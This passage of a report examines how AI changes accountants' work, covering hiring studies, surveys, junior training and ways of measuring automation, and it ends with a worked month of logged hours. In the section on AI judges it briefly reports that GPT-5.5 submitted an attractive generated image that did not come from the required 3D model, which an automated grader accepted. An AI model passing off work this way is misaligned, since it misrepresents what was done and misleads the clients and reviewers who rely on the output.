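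Gallemore expects the change to be much larger for juniors. He says a company that used to employ 10 or 20 junior accountants might now keep only two, who would oversee the process. These numbers are his illustration, and the study didn't measure them.

### Audit offices that hired AI staff

Audit firms, by contrast, seem to have employed more auditors after hiring AI staff. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* (Law and Shen, 2024) used more than 407,000 résumés to identify which of 648 American audit offices, belonging to 163 firms, hired AI staff between 2011 and 2019, and when. Law and Shen estimated that after its first such hire, an office had about 4.3% more auditors than it would have had if it had grown at the same rate as offices without AI staff. The increase was mainly in junior and mid-level auditors.

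A comparison like this removes permanent differences between offices, such as size or location, but not the effect of a boom that leads an office to recruit auditors and AI staff at the same time. Law and Shen therefore also used the local supply of people with AI skills, which makes AI staff easier to hire but shouldn't directly raise the demand for auditors. Their result held. The assumption about demand is plausible but not certain, because cities with many AI workers could also have fast-growing companies that need audits.

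Law and Shen's conclusion contradicts that of Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues, who found in 2022 that AI reduced the growth rate of auditor jobs and concluded that it "ultimately displaces human auditors". Law and Shen point out that slower growth still means more jobs. They also found that the earlier result was fragile, because it depended on controlling for both firm size and big four membership, which overlap heavily.

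The 11 audit partners interviewed didn't think that AI had replaced auditors or would, and several said that headcount had risen as business grew. Partners have reasons to say this to researchers and staff whether or not it is true. Audit fees also didn't fall, which is more persuasive evidence. The partners attributed this to the cost of the AI, continued compliance with auditing standards, and higher pay. In Böke and colleagues' data, by contrast, companies that invested in AI themselves paid much less for their audits. A company with cleaner records might be cheaper to audit even if the auditor's own AI saves nothing.

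Companies with AI advertised for fewer accountants, while audit offices with AI employed more auditors. This could be partly because one study counts job postings and the other counts people. It could also be because a company has only one set of accounts to produce, so it can turn savings directly into fewer staff, while an audit office sells its work and can use savings to win clients. If it wins those clients from other offices, though, the 4.3% could partly be jobs that moved between audit firms, and the comparison would overstate the effect on the profession as a whole.

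AI can greatly reduce the work in an audit without replacing the auditor. Law and Shen cite a study in which drones and counting software cut the time for a stock count from 681 hours to 19. Auditors can then use the time to look at stock that seems unlikely to sell. The offices with AI staff gave more accurate going-concern opinions, and their clients were less likely to have to withdraw and restate their accounts.

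### What employers plan

Firms' plans are a better guide to the effects of current AI than studies that end in 2019 or 2023, though plans change. For *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) surveyed German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025, writing to more than 80,000 addresses from the official register. The advisers first estimated how much of the core work in four occupations a computer could do. A random selection then saw estimates from the German employment agency's research institute, which were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors.

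Most advisers had guessed too low, and those who saw the figures raised their estimates, especially for clerks. Yet they didn't change their plans to hire or dismiss staff, or the vacancies they later advertised. They did expect higher revenue and profit, but almost no extra wage growth. Because German tax advisers charge according to a fixed fee schedule, Brüll and colleagues argue that the extra revenue has to come from clerks serving more clients.

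So an employer can believe that a machine could do every core task of a job and still intend to fill it. German tax firms had struggled for years to recruit clerks, which helps explain this. A firm that is turning clients away uses a more productive clerk to take them on, so it still has a reason to fill the job. A firm with no clients waiting might not. Among advisers who already used AI regularly, the information reduced plans both to dismiss staff and to hire them. The survey asked about the next few years, and the models of early 2025 could do much less than those of late 2026.

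In a more recent German survey, *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 firms between June and August 2026 to imagine a lasting need for more capacity. For a randomly chosen group, the work was standardised and clearly structured. For the others, it needed professional judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving. Managers given the complex work were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior, and considered human oversight slightly more important.

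Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, the difference in answers comes from the type of work. But the managers were answering about an imaginary vacancy. The complex version combines three features, so the experiment can't show whether managers thought AI would be worse at judgement or would lack information that only colleagues have. Neither description mentions clients, and the firms surveyed included media agencies and factories as well as tax consultancies.

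Managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring of entry-level staff over the next two years, as Rost and Stephany had predicted. They expected to hire fewer experienced workers too, although the fall was smaller. Rost and Stephany had wrongly predicted that AI would increase hiring of experienced workers, reasoning that firms would need more people to supervise it.

### Graduate hiring

By 2025, large accounting firms had begun to hire fewer graduates. *Business Insider* reported that year that an internal presentation at PwC in the United States showed plans to cut annual campus hiring of new associates from 3,242 to 2,197 by 2028, a fall of about a third. The British press reported that firms' latest annual cuts in graduate intake ranged from 6% at PwC to 29% at KPMG. AI is one of several reasons. Firms had also hired too many people after the pandemic, fewer staff were leaving, and offices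 in countries such as India had taken over much of the basic work.

Studies of the wider economy, several of which Rost and Stephany review, also disagree about how much of the decline in junior jobs is due to AI. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell substantially in the occupations most exposed to AI compared with less exposed ones, with no such gap for experienced workers. But people can often do exposed jobs from home, and Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI and junior hiring weakens when they account for remote work. Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. A study of online job postings in 110 economies found that postings in exposed occupations fell after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones.

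Undergraduate accounting enrolment in the United States has risen by 25% since 2023, according to American Institute of CPAs figures that Runyon cites. If large firms carry out their plans, more graduates will compete for fewer places there. This might help smaller practices that have long struggled to recruit.

### Where the saved time went

Choi and Xie found that accountants who used AI spent a larger share of their time on client communication, which fits the idea that people's work is moving towards stakeholders such as clients, managers and lenders. These accountants also spent a larger share on quality assurance, which means checking the books, and an accountant can do most of that alone. The 3.5 hours a week freed from data entry therefore went partly to stakeholder work and partly to a new kind of well-defined work that exists because the software makes mistakes.

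Shares of time can also mislead. Suppose an accountant works 40 hours a week, including 12 on data entry and eight talking to clients. If AI cuts the data entry to 7.7 hours and she goes home earlier, data entry falls from 30% of her week to about 21.5%, and client communication rises from 20% to over 22%, although she still talks to clients for eight hours. The AI users in the study billed more hours, so most of them probably didn't go home early, but the extra hours may not have been spent with clients.

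Evidence from auditing is similarly mixed. Law and Shen analysed 34,839 job postings and found that audit offices with AI staff asked more often for "soft skills". Their definition includes customer service, which is stakeholder work, but also cognitive ability and efficiency, which aren't. The offices also wanted general software skills but showed no extra demand for specialist ones such as machine learning.

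German tax advisers mostly expect new technical work. Those who saw the automation estimates anticipated new tasks in legal technology, compliance monitoring and instructing AI systems, and they planned more training. None of these tasks obviously involves talking with clients, though clerks who take on extra clients will have more of those conversations. The owner of a small practice might reasonably spend her first year with AI learning to use it, and only later offer her clients more advice. Surveys from 2024 and 2025 would then pick up the learning but miss the added advice.

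Accountants may not spend the time they save on giving advice, partly because somebody has to buy it. Penrose's owner wants to know whether she can afford two more fitters, but she doesn't want an hour of advice every week. If the outside accountant saves three hours a month on Penrose's books, the owner might use one of them for advice and expect to pay less for the other two. The accountant can fill those two hours only with work for another client.

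### How juniors learn judgement

Juniors traditionally learned the trade by doing work that AI now does, such as matching invoices and drafting reconciliations, and by watching a senior find their mistakes. Carl Mayes, who leads a programme on new accountants' skills at the American Institute of CPAs, told Runyon that juniors picked up judgement "by osmosis" from the colleagues beside them. Remote work and the offshoring of basic tasks had weakened this way of learning before AI did.

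In discussions with more than 1,000 members, the institute found gaps in technical basics, professional habits such as scepticism, and knowing when AI is wrong. Tax firms reported that over half of their new staff needed extra teaching on elementary topics such as debits, credits and accruals. Using AI at work can hardly have caused this, since these staff had only just started. But it means many juniors start out unable to judge the software's suggestions.

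Mayes wants trainees to do the work themselves before they supervise an AI system that does it. He asks "how do you know what good looks like" if you have never done it. One firm he knows has built a game that takes staff through a series of simulated tax returns before they see a live one that software has filled in. He also suggests that juniors work through past returns and audits during quiet months. A large firm has instead halved its technical training and used the time for critical-thinking exercises, which seems risky if recruits are unsure about debits and credits.

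Simulation has advantages over the old apprenticeship. A trainer can plant a duplicate invoice in every tenth set of books, whereas a junior at Penrose might wait a year to see one. A trainee also finds out at once whether she was right, while in ordinary practice she may never learn that a reserve was too low, because she has changed jobs by the time the customer fails to pay. Simulated cases could also include AI suggestions with low confidence scores, to teach the habit that separated seniors from juniors in Choi and Xie's data.

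However, seniors may not have acquired that habit from years of data entry. Accountants who were poor at spotting errors may have left the profession, leaving those who were always better at it. In that case a firm could cut the routine years and lose little, as long as it still chose its people well. To find out, firms would have to randomly assign recruits to train either by hand or with AI from the start, then compare them after several years. Choi and Xie's study raises the question of accountants who have never worked without AI but has no data on it.

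Professionals disagree about how AI affects the development of judgement. In a Thomson Reuters survey that Runyon describes, 48% feared that AI was harming the development of independent judgement, but tax professionals expected people to need a year less with AI to develop judgement that others trust. Both could be right if AI speeds up learning for people who question its answers and slows it for those who don't. Thomson Reuters sells software to tax firms, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as one that better tools and training can solve.

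Money may be a bigger obstacle to training juniors than teaching methods are. Suppose a junior costs a firm $80,000 a year and does work that would otherwise cost $85,000. Her work covers her cost, so her training is in effect free. If AI can do the same work for $15,000, training her in effect costs the firm $65,000 a year, or $195,000 over three years, and a competitor can then hire her away. Every firm would like experienced accountants, but each has a reason to let the others train them. Firms could ask trainees to accept lower pay or to stay for a fixed period, and professional bodies could require a minimum amount of supervised practice, as medicine does.

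What juniors learn about particular people is probably the hardest part to simulate. Planted errors can teach a trainee to notice that a $575 payment has no receipt. But a clerk who has asked Penrose's workshop manager about his card payments every month for three years knows that he answers texts and ignores emails, and that "bits for the van" usually means something the company shouldn't be paying for.

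## How to measure automation when a job is split this way

The usual measures of automation would miss what Penrose's clerk has learned about the workshop manager. Researchers rate tasks by how much AI could help with them, count the tasks people already use AI for, grade AI's answers to professional assignments, and compare its work with projects that clients paid freelancers to do. All four methods cover well-defined tasks far better than work with stakeholders, and none measures the hours AI saves in a particular job.

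### Exposure scores

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the best-known forecast for accountants, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of computerisation, and bookkeeping clerks 98%. They worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to judge whether computers could do all the tasks of 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. The model used nine features that they thought made a job hard for machines, including negotiation, persuasion and originality.

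The 94% was Frey and Osborne's estimate of the chance that technology could do an accountant's whole job, perhaps within a decade or two. Many readers took it to mean that 94% of accounting work, or 94% of accountants, would disappear. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects the number of accountants and auditors to grow. This doesn't disprove the estimate, because Frey and Osborne were judging what computers could do, whether or not employers chose to use them. But a single probability for an occupation doesn't show an employer which of an accountant's tasks to hand over.

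Later researchers scored individual tasks. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and her colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4 both applied this rule. GPT-4 rated all of accountants' tasks as exposed when it allowed for software that others might build around the model. But Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* that Eloundou's team estimated AI could fully automate only about 1.86% of all tasks without human oversight.

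Both figures can be right. If AI halved the time for every task in a 160-hour month, the accountant would work 80 hours and still do every task herself. All her work would be exposed to AI, but AI would only have assisted her.

Exposure scores also conflict. Schaal notes that a score based on patents has a correlation of only 0.31 with one based on AI test results, where 1 is perfect agreement. His own ratings correlate much better with those of Eloundou and colleagues, at 0.72, but not at all with scores from before language models. An employer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same job depending on which index it used.

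In principle these scores cover the whole job, because official task lists include meetings and negotiations. Ranjit and colleagues surveyed 202 workers about 171 tasks they knew well. They associated less exposed tasks with emotional awareness, relationships and in-person contact, and more exposed tasks with creativity, happiness and freedom. That fits the claim that stakeholder work will stay with people. But the exposure ratings came from matching tasks with patents, so they measure how much inventors have worked on a task, not whether AI fails when someone gives it that task.

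### Records of AI use

AI companies can also see what people use their products for. Anthropic matches conversations with Claude to the US government's list of occupational tasks, and Microsoft researchers have done something similar with Bing Copilot. According to Schaal, the Copilot records correlated above 0.7 with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues. This is good evidence that the scores identify the kinds of work people use AI for.

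The records are weaker evidence of automation. In its first report, in February 2025, Anthropic classed 43% of conversations as automation, meaning that the user handed over the task with little discussion, and the other 57% as augmentation. This report uses a stricter definition, in which AI automates a task only if no person does or redoes it, and a chat record usually ends before anyone decides whether to redo the work. Suppose Penrose's clerk pastes a bank statement into Claude and asks for the unmatched entries. The record includes the reconciliation but not the 20 minutes she spends checking it or the day she waits for the workshop manager. If she also asks Claude to draft a message to him, the record includes some correspondence, but the stakeholder work is getting him to answer.

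A lack of records of chatbot use doesn't mean that AI can't do the work, since a practice may forbid its staff to put clients' data into a chatbot. An employer's own accounting software is a better source because it can log which entries an AI system posted and which of them a person later changed.

### Graded professional tasks

For its GDPval test, OpenAI had experienced professionals write 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including accountants and auditors. Each requires a piece of professional work, such as a quote for a customer or a report on an insurance claim, and takes a person about seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's version with a professional's and judge which is better. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work in 60% of tasks and called a tie in another 14%.

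That 74% doesn't mean a 74% saving. Suppose an accountant lets AI try a task first, spends r hours checking the answer, and does the whole task herself if the answer isn't good enough. If the task takes her t hours and AI succeeds with probability p, her expected time is

r + (1 − p) × t

If the AI's answer is usable 74% of the time and an accountant would need seven hours to do the task herself, the expected time with an hour of checking is 2.8 hours, a saving of 60%. If checking takes three hours, the expected time is 4.8 hours and the saving is 31%. A test that scores only the finished document can't distinguish between the two cases. The calculation assumes that the accountant recognises a bad answer, which is harder when it looks professional.

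GDPval puts all the necessary information in the instructions and attached files, and nobody can ask a question or change their mind halfway through. It therefore tests well-defined tasks, and technical judgement to the extent that experts reward it, but not scoping or blockers. Brand and Burnham, who work with Epoch AI, conclude that even AI with very high scores on such tests would change professional jobs without replacing them. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more on planning, delegating and checking.

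More recent rankings can't be turned into a share of work. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses OpenAI's tasks but compares AI models with one another, so its ratings don't measure how often a model would beat an accountant. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, closely followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, with one DeepSeek model fixed at 1,600. On the usual Elo scale, Claude's 266-point lead over that model means winning about 82% of comparisons with it.

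A test score depends at least as much on the choice of tasks as on the model. The research firm SemiAnalysis launched the GDPx test in November 2026 with 206 tasks from 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that GDPval's occupations should not have been chosen by their share of the economy, and that a test should concentrate on fields where the strongest models are worth paying for. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest GDPx score, 19.3%. GPT-5.2 Pro, a much weaker model, reached 74% on GDPval, so the gap comes from harder tasks and different grading. Neither percentage applies to an accountant's monthly work unless her tasks resemble those in the test.

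### Paid freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients on Upwork. Each project includes the original brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished product. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5. Trained reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

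At launch in 2025, the best agent had a rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% (38 of the 240 projects), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the rate is probably higher now.

This measures automation in the strict sense more closely than a GDPval score does, because a project counts only if the client could use it as it is. It doesn't show whether anyone would save money. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If every attempt cost that much, a client would pay about $950 per acceptable project, compared with the $633 freelancers charged on average. The real cost was lower, since the researchers set the limit high enough for most attempts to finish below it.

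The test is a poor guide to accounting because most of its projects involve design, video, audio or architecture. Scale Labs also excluded any project that needed direct contact with the client, which removed much of the stakeholder work. One result does apply to accounting. The models' success rate didn't fall as projects took people longer, and the models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. So a firm can't assume that AI will take over its short tasks before its long ones.

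### When AI does the rating

Testing AI on every task in a large organisation would be slow and expensive, so researchers often ask a language model to estimate what AI could do. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) did this for the UK Civil Service in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*. They extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 job adverts and had eight models rate, from 0 to 1, the share of each task's content that current AI could perform. The average rating was 0.36 after weighting to match the actual workforce.

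Differences between tasks within a single role accounted for 65% of the variation in scores, while profession and grade together explained only 4%. That supports measuring tasks instead of giving every accountant the same score. In the second year after ChatGPT's release, jobs whose average score was one standard deviation higher had about 10% fewer new vacancies relative to earlier years. Ledingham and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the drop.

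The worked example is an advert for a post in a human resources team that reports on matters such as pay, diversity and absence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated regular reporting at 0.6. It gave 0.2 to each of three tasks that involve other people: engaging with stakeholders, acting as the contact for customers, and communicating with senior leaders. These ratings are weak support for the claim that AI takes the well-defined tasks and leaves stakeholder work, because the 0.2 scores are one model's opinion of three lines in one advert. The eight models' average ratings for the same tasks were between 0.26 and 0.31.

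Sonnet's ratings were also unusually low overall. Ledingham and colleagues asked 15 people who develop AI tools for the Civil Service to rate 71 tasks, and Sonnet's scores were 0.17 below theirs on average. The mean of the eight models was much closer to the panel's scores and ranked the tasks in nearly the same order. The people's ratings differed from one another more than the models' did. An average of several models is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a panel of experts, but both sets of ratings are judgments about what AI could do, and nobody tested an AI system on the tasks.

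The scores also changed for reasons unrelated to the work. Removing the numerical bands from the instructions lowered the scores by 13% on average. Older versions of two of the models gave scores about 0.1 lower and ranked the jobs differently. The average score for economists' tasks was 0.39 when the models rated tasks from Civil Service adverts, 0.53 with the US government's task list and 0.61 with an international one. Records of Claude use only weakly supported the scores. The correlation between a task's score and its similarity to the tasks people bring to Claude was 0.28, far below the figure for Copilot, but Ledingham and colleagues compared the wording of individual tasks and did not count how often people used AI for each.

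A more basic problem is that the instructions partly produce the low scores for stakeholder work. The scale reserves 0.0 for tasks that need physical presence, "in-person live judgement" or abilities that AI lacks. In a later exercise on redesigning teams, the prompt included the rule that AI can't take over a task that needs "trust built through an ongoing human relationship". A model that follows those instructions will leave stakeholder work to people, so the exercise can't test whether AI could do it.

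AI judges also have trouble with finished work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it until it matched human reviewers on older models. It then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, while human reviewers had found 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, and a judge would have needed to open the 3D model to see that the picture didn't come from it. AI grading worked much better in APEX-Accounting, where accountants had first listed what a correct answer must contain. An employer can reasonably use AI to check work against such a list, but people should write the list and grade a sample themselves.

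### Logging one job's hours

Job adverts don't say how long each task takes. Ledingham and colleagues assumed that each task in an advert takes three quarters as long as the one before, and they suspect that adverts leave out routine administration. An employer doesn't have to guess, because it can log the hours:

1. List the month's tasks by their output, and log the hours that people spend on each for a few months before AI arrives.
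2. Sort the tasks into well-defined tasks, technical judgement and stakeholder work.
3. Once people start using AI, record for each task whether it finished the work unaided, did part of it, or did none.
4. Log the time people spend reviewing and correcting AI's work, and the time each hand-off takes.
5. Note the days on which the work stood still, and whom it was waiting for.

A task is stakeholder work if finishing it requires someone else's information, agreement or confidence. Otherwise, it is well defined if two competent accountants with the same file would reach the same answer, and technical judgement if they would not. The March bank reconciliation at Penrose has to be listed as two tasks, because matching the entries is well defined and asking about the $575 payment is stakeholder work. Since the boundaries aren't always obvious, two people should sort the list separately and report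 the hours for tasks they classified differently.

A task counts as finished by AI unaided if no person does or redoes it, even if someone checks it. The hours credited to AI are those the task used to take a person, not the computer's running time. If a reviewer redoes a reconciliation, the task adds no hours to AI's total, and her time still counts as a labor cost.

Workloads vary by month, so an employer should compare one quarter-end with another, not with a quiet February. A practice with 40 similar clients can do better by using AI for 20 of them, chosen at random, and comparing the two groups over the same months. This avoids the weakness in Choi and Xie's survey, where most of the accountants who used AI had chosen to use it. The practice should also have someone redo a tenth of the tasks from scratch without seeing the AI's answers. Otherwise, it would count hours as saved even when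 the AI had made mistakes that nobody noticed.

### A worked month

Suppose an accountant at a small practice works 160 hours in a month. She spends 90 on well-defined tasks, 30 on technical judgement and 40 on stakeholder work. Then AI takes over tasks that used to fill 81 of the 90 well-defined hours, and she spends 15 hours reviewing its work, including the hand-offs. The percentages are rounded:

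| Kind of work | Her hours before | Her hours after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-defined tasks she still does | 90 | 9 | 56% | 10% |
| Reviewing AI's work, with hand-offs | 0 | 15 | 0% | 16% |
| Technical judgement | 30 | 30 | 19% | 32% |
| Stakeholder work | 40 | 40 | 25% | 43% |
| Total | 160 | 94 | | |

Three different numbers could describe this month. AI automates 90% of the well-defined work (81 of 90 hours) and 51% of all the work (81 of 160), but it saves only 41% of her time, because the reviewing uses up 15 of the 81 hours. If H is her total hours, A the hours of work that AI finishes and R the hours of reviewing, the saving is

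(A − R) / H = (81 − 15) / 160 ≈ 41%

The result depends heavily on R. If she has to trace every entry back to its document and reviewing takes 40 hours, she works 119 hours and saves 26% of her time. If reviewing takes 81 hours, she saves nothing, although AI still "automates" half her job.

The example also assumes that AI does none of the technical judgement, which is probably too cautious given how well current models found the supported figure in the audit cases. If AI did half of those 30 hours of work and she needed five hours to check it, she would work 84 hours in total.

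Stakeholder work rises from 25% of her job to 43% although she spends exactly as long with clients as before. With S for her stakeholder hours, the new share is

S / (H − A + R)

which is larger than S / H whenever A is greater than R. Any AI system that saves time on the rest of the job will therefore raise the share of stakeholder work, whatever she does with her free hours. If she fills them with more clients like the ones she has, she can handle 160 / 94, or 1.7 times as much work, and her stakeholder hours rise from 40 to 68. If she goes home early, they stay at 40. The log should report both hours and shares.

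Sorting the hours differently can affect the result more than a moderate change in AI's performance. If two accountants disagree about whether ten of the 40 stakeholder hours are technical judgement, the share of stakeholder work after AI could be anywhere from 32% to 43%. If AI instead did 76 of the 90 hours, with the same reviewing time, the share would only fall from 43% to 40%.

### Days spent waiting

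Hours aren't the only thing an owner cares about. She may want to know when she will get her accounts. Suppose a month-end close takes ten days, and on six of them nobody can go any further until a supplier, a manager or the bank answers. Faster processing shortens only the other four. If AI doubles the speed of processing, the close takes

6 + 4 / 2 = 8 days

and even instant processing leaves six. The accountant may have saved 41% of her hours, but the owner gets her figures two days earlier.

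The log should count only the days on which waiting held up the whole close. If the accountant can reconcile the bank account while she waits for a freelancer's invoice, the wait has not yet delayed the close. A log like this for the accountants in Choi and Xie's survey would have shown whether their quicker closes came from faster processing or from shorter waits. If the log also recorded who caused each wait, Penrose could tell whether it would gain more from a better AI system or from requiring the sales manager to write down his promises.

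### How the numbers mislead

The most common mistake is to read a score, such as the 65% in Epoch AI's test, as the share of work AI has automated. If the 90 well-defined hours were split into ten tasks of nine hours each, an AI that met 65% of the requirements on every task would finish none of them and automate no hours. An AI that did six tasks perfectly, half of a seventh and none of the rest would also score 65%, but it would automate 54 hours. If an accountant can use the AI's partly finished draft to complete a nine-hour task in four hours, the five hours she saves count as assistance in the log.

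People can also protect a theory from contrary evidence by relabelling tasks. In the worked month, nine well-defined hours remain with the accountant because AI did those tasks badly. She might well decide that they needed judgement and relabel them. AI's record would then be 81 hours out of 81, and the claim that AI can do well-defined tasks would be true by definition. The same problem arises if the profession starts calling reserves "routine" once AI sets them well. To prevent this, the practice should sort its tasks before AI tries them and keep the labels for at least a year. Anyone who wants to relabel a task should have to give a reason that doesn't mention AI, such as a second accountant reaching a different answer from the same file.

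Some tasks disappear. If Penrose brings in payment cards that require a receipt, nobody has to chase receipts any more, so AI hasn't taken over that stakeholder work. A log that records only who did each task would either miss this change or credit it to AI, so it also needs to record which tasks have stopped and why.

New tasks also appear, and an old task list won't include them. Ledingham and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 redesign 10,000 Civil Service roles on the assumption that AI could do more of the routine work. Administration fell from 30% to 25% of working time, while assurance, which includes checks and audits, rose from 9% to 14.5%. Stakeholder engagement stayed at 10.5%, or rose to 10.8% when they told the model to fill freed time only with work that AI couldn't already do well. These are a language model's suggestions, and no manager has tried them, but accountants in Choi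 and Xie's survey also reported spending more time on quality checks. In a separate exercise with whole teams, a model rated the new checking tasks at around 0.5, so AI might later take over part of the checking.

Work can also move to people whose time isn't logged. Suppose an AI system closes Penrose's books by emailing the owner 20 questions that the accountant used to answer from memory. The accountant saves four hours, but the owner spends three hours replying. If only the accountant keeps a log, the employer will measure a saving of four hours when the real saving is one. Wherever AI asks a client or colleague to do something new, the employer should estimate their time as well.

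Finally, people are poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but there is no reason to think people have become better at estimating their time. Accountants already log billable hours, which helps, but staff who fear for their jobs may overstate how long reviewing takes, so timestamps from the accounting software are a useful check.

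### Results that would count against the split

The log is worth keeping only if it could show that the division between well-defined tasks and stakeholder work is mistaken. For example, if two accountants sort a month's tasks separately and still disagree about a quarter of the hours after discussing them, the categories are too vague to use for measurement. The division would also be unusable if most stakeholder work came in two-minute questions scattered through other tasks, since nobody could log it separately.

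The category also has to predict what AI can do. The split would be useful if AI finished 90% of a practice's well-defined tasks, 60% of its technical judgements and 15% of its stakeholder work. If the figures were 60%, 55% and 60%, it would not help with planning, and an employer would do better with another guide, such as how many files a task needs. Consistent failure on well-defined tasks would also count against the split. The low scores in the July version of APEX-Accounting don't settle this, because Mercor picked the tasks for their difficulty. If AI still failed as often on a practice's ordinary tasks after several more generations of models, the important boundary would lie within the well-defined work.

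Testing whether AI can do stakeholder work takes more care, because an agent without a mailbox will fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. Penrose would have to give the agent the same access and authority as the clerk, let it remember past conversations, and randomly assign each of them half of each month's questions. It could then compare how many questions they settle within two days. If the clerk settles 80 out of 100 and the agent 78, the claim that AI can't do this work would be hard to defend. With 100 questions each, a gap of less than about 11 percentage points could be due to chance, so a small company would need a year or more of questions. A long test is also useful because colleagues who answer a new agent out of curiosity may ignore it by the sixth month. The test should also include some disputes like the one over the showroom's kitchens, since an agent might be good at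 collecting receipts but bad at dealing with a sales manager who has something to hide.

The claim that people's work shifts towards stakeholders should be tested in hours, because the share of time spent on stakeholder work rises whenever AI saves time on other tasks. Suppose a practice has ten accountants, like the one in the worked month, and they spend a total of 400 hours a month on stakeholder work. If the practice wins enough new clients to keep all ten busy, the total rises to about 680 hours. If it keeps the same clients and dismisses four accountants, each of the remaining six spends about 67 hours on stakeholder work, up from 40, but the total is still 400. A survey of those six would find almost the same change in their jobs as in the practice that grew. To tell the two cases apart, the log has to include the hours of the four who left.
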